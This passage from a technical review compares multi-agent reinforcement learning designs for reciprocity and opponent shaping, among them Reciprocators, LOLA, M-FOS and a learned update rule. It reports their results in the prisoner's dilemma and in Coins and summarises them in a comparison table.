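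A co-player could also use this to manipulate the agent. If the co-player defected often enough for defection to become its usual behaviour, its defections would no longer count as harm. Zhou and colleagues make this harder by training the estimates on many past episodes and updating them only at intervals.

A Reciprocator differs from an imitating agent mainly in how it judges its own behaviour. It estimates directly how its actions affect the co-player's return, instead of putting itself in the co-player's position. It could therefore repay help with a different kind of help.

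An imitator can at best avoid a penalty by being generous, while a Reciprocator that owes help earns extra reward for giving it. When two Reciprocators use the same estimates, their balances are always opposite. If one harms the other, the victim earns extra reward for retaliating, and the offender earns extra reward for making amends. Either response brings both balances back towards 0, so a single defection need not start the endless retaliation that it starts between two strict tit-for-tat players. In Coins, two Reciprocators each averaged about 8 points per 32 steps.

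An independent re-test of the Reciprocator had more mixed results. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) reproduced the prisoner's dilemma results with the released code but not with the formula in the original paper, and they marked their check in Coins as doubtful. In their prisoner's dilemma tournament, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the Reciprocator came seventh of nine, just ahead of a simple selfish learner, although it did better with a copy of itself than most entrants did. It needed 2,048 practice matches for every update. Each contest lasted only 50 scored matches, which may have been too short for a method that works by gradually changing its co-player's behaviour.

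### Inferring motives and managing a reputation

These agents all judge a co-player by the effects of its actions. The Bayesian Reciprocator, which Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues published in 2025, instead infers the co-player's motives. It values another player's payoff only to the extent that it believes that player cooperates on the same terms, and it updates this belief from the player's actions. In evolutionary competitions it displaced fixed rules such as tit-for-tat. Those competitions do not show whether it would lead a reinforcement learner to cooperate.

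Lin and colleagues developed the reciprocity gradient for indirect reciprocity. Agents meet in pairs, and one decides how much to donate to the other. The recipient then issues a public signal about the donor, which affects how later partners treat the donor. An ordinary learner struggles to connect a donation now with a stranger's generosity much later. Lin and colleagues' agent learns models of how others donate and signal, then uses them to calculate how its donation affects the recipient's signal and, through that signal, what later partners give it.

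For example, suppose an agent loses 1 point for each extra unit it donates, the recipient gains 3 points per unit, and each extra unit raises the donor's reputation by 0.5. If later partners donate 0.4 units more for each point of reputation, the agent gets back 3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 points from each of them. After two partners, it has gained 1.2 points, more than the 1 point it lost. The reciprocity gradient performs this calculation for every action and signal at once, including effects that pass through several other agents.

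In the main test, one learning agent played with two agents that followed fixed rules. One always defected, and the other was more generous when it and its partner had good reputations. The learning agent earned 99% of the reference score for full cooperation, while agents trained with standard methods learned to give almost nothing to anyone. When each pair met only once in each role, so that direct reciprocity was impossible, the score fell to 79%. The agent still donated selectively, but it sent the same signal about everyone. These tests show that the agent can learn to reciprocate in a population that already does, but not that it can make selfish learners cooperate, because none of the other agents was learning.

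### Shaping how the co-player learns

A selfish learner's policy changes in response to its rewards, so an agent that understands this process can try to steer it. Researchers call this opponent shaping. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) introduced a method known as LOLA, in which an agent evaluates its policy against the policy that its co-player will have after the co-player's next update:

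$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \eta_i \nabla_{\theta_i} J_i(\theta_i,\, \theta_j + \Delta\theta_j), \qquad \Delta\theta_j = \eta_j \nabla_{\theta_j} J_j(\theta_i, \theta_j)$$

J is a player's expected return, θ its policy's parameters and η its learning rate. An ordinary learner leaves out the co-player's update, $\Delta\theta_j$. That update depends on $\theta_i$, so a LOLA agent's objective can include the benefit of retaliating more readily, which would push the co-player towards cooperation.

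LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma without any term for reciprocity in their rewards. This surprised the researchers, according to Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of unexpected results in machine learning. The LOLA paper calls anticipating the co-player's learning step crucial for reciprocity to emerge. That claim now seems too strong, since Weis and colleagues' agents learned to cooperate by training with varied partners.

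Zhou and colleagues tested LOLA in their prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection −2. Two LOLA agents earned −1.09 each, close to full cooperation. When a LOLA agent played a selfish learner, the agent earned −1.30 and the learner −1.52. Both did better than under mutual defection, but the LOLA agent gained more. LOLA also needs access to the co-player's parameters or a model of them. With such a model, two LOLA agents in Coins earned only about 2 points per 32 steps, a quarter of what two Reciprocators earned.

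*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) removed the need to calculate the co-player's updates. Its agent, M-FOS, treats each episode of the co-player's training as one move in a longer game and learns by trial and error how to steer that training. This requires repeating the training many times, each time with co-players that start afresh. M-FOS learned to extort selfish learners, as Weis and colleagues' agents did. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, M-FOS earned −0.65 and the selfish learner earned −1.88, which is barely better than mutual defection. M-FOS agents cooperated with one another only after training together under a special scheme.

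M-FOS's advantage over more sophisticated opponents is less certain. The M-FOS paper reports that it also exploited LOLA, earning −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09, but Zhou and colleagues found that both earned −1.02. Reciprocators did nearly as well as M-FOS when playing against it, earning −1.06 to its −0.98.

Lee and colleagues trained a network to serve as the agent's update rule. After each match, the network takes in what happened in each situation and outputs a change to the agent's probability of cooperating there. During play it uses only the agent's own observations and payoffs, so it comes closer to an independent learner than LOLA or M-FOS. However, it first trains over many simulated lifetimes, 40% of them against selfish learners and 40% against copies of itself.

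By the end of 50 matches in the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish learner paired with this agent cooperated in 93% of rounds, while the agent cooperated in only 16%. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the learner gets about 0.6 points per round at those rates, less than the 1 point it would get from mutual defection. The learner makes whatever small change looks best at the moment, so a co-player that keeps changing can lead it to a worse outcome than it would have reached alone. When Lee and colleagues had the agent play its final policy from the first match onwards, the learner cooperated in only 14% of rounds, so the cooperation came from the sequence of changes in the agent's policy and can't be explained by a fixed strategy of reward and punishment.

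Two copies of the agent reached 99.8% cooperation in the final rounds. But when the agent trained against copies of itself, the program gave each agent the average of their two scores, so they had a shared interest in cooperating. In Coins, the learned rule was almost identical to an ordinary policy-gradient update, and the agent did not shape its co-player.

A high cooperation rate in a selfish learner can therefore result from reciprocity or exploitation, and only the other agent's behaviour distinguishes the two. Among the designs that don't use the co-player's rewards or parameters, only imitation and reciprocal Q-augmentation have produced sustained mutual cooperation with a selfish learner.

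| Design | What it needs beyond its own observations and reward | Response to defection | Demonstrated effect on a selfish learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (Eccles and colleagues) | The innovator's states and actions; a symmetric game if it learns niceness | Gradually matches it | Cooperates in Cleanup and Harvest, partly in Coins |
| Approximate Markov tit-for-tat (Lerer and Peysakhovich) | The partner's rewards, joint training in advance and usually a simulator | Defects for long enough to cancel the gain | Cooperates in Coins with a fixed agent |
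| Reciprocal Q-augmentation (Morri and colleagues) | The co-player's actions, the full state and similar roles | Punishes for a set time | Cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt; unclear in the small Cleanup |
| Reciprocators (Zhou and colleagues) | The co-player's actions and rewards | Earns extra reward for returning harm until the balance is even | Cooperates more in Coins and the prisoner's dilemma, sometimes in cycles |
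| Reciprocity gradient (Lin and colleagues) | Public signals and learned models of the others | Learns to donate according to reputation | Not tested |
| LOLA | The co-player's parameters and rewards, or a model of its policy | Learns tit-for-tat | Both gain, but the learner gains less |
| M-FOS | Many repeated training runs against fresh co-players | Learns extortion | The learner gains almost nothing |
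| Learned update rule (Lee and colleagues) | Long prior training against other learners | Changes its policy after every match | Cooperates in 93% of rounds and ends up worse off |
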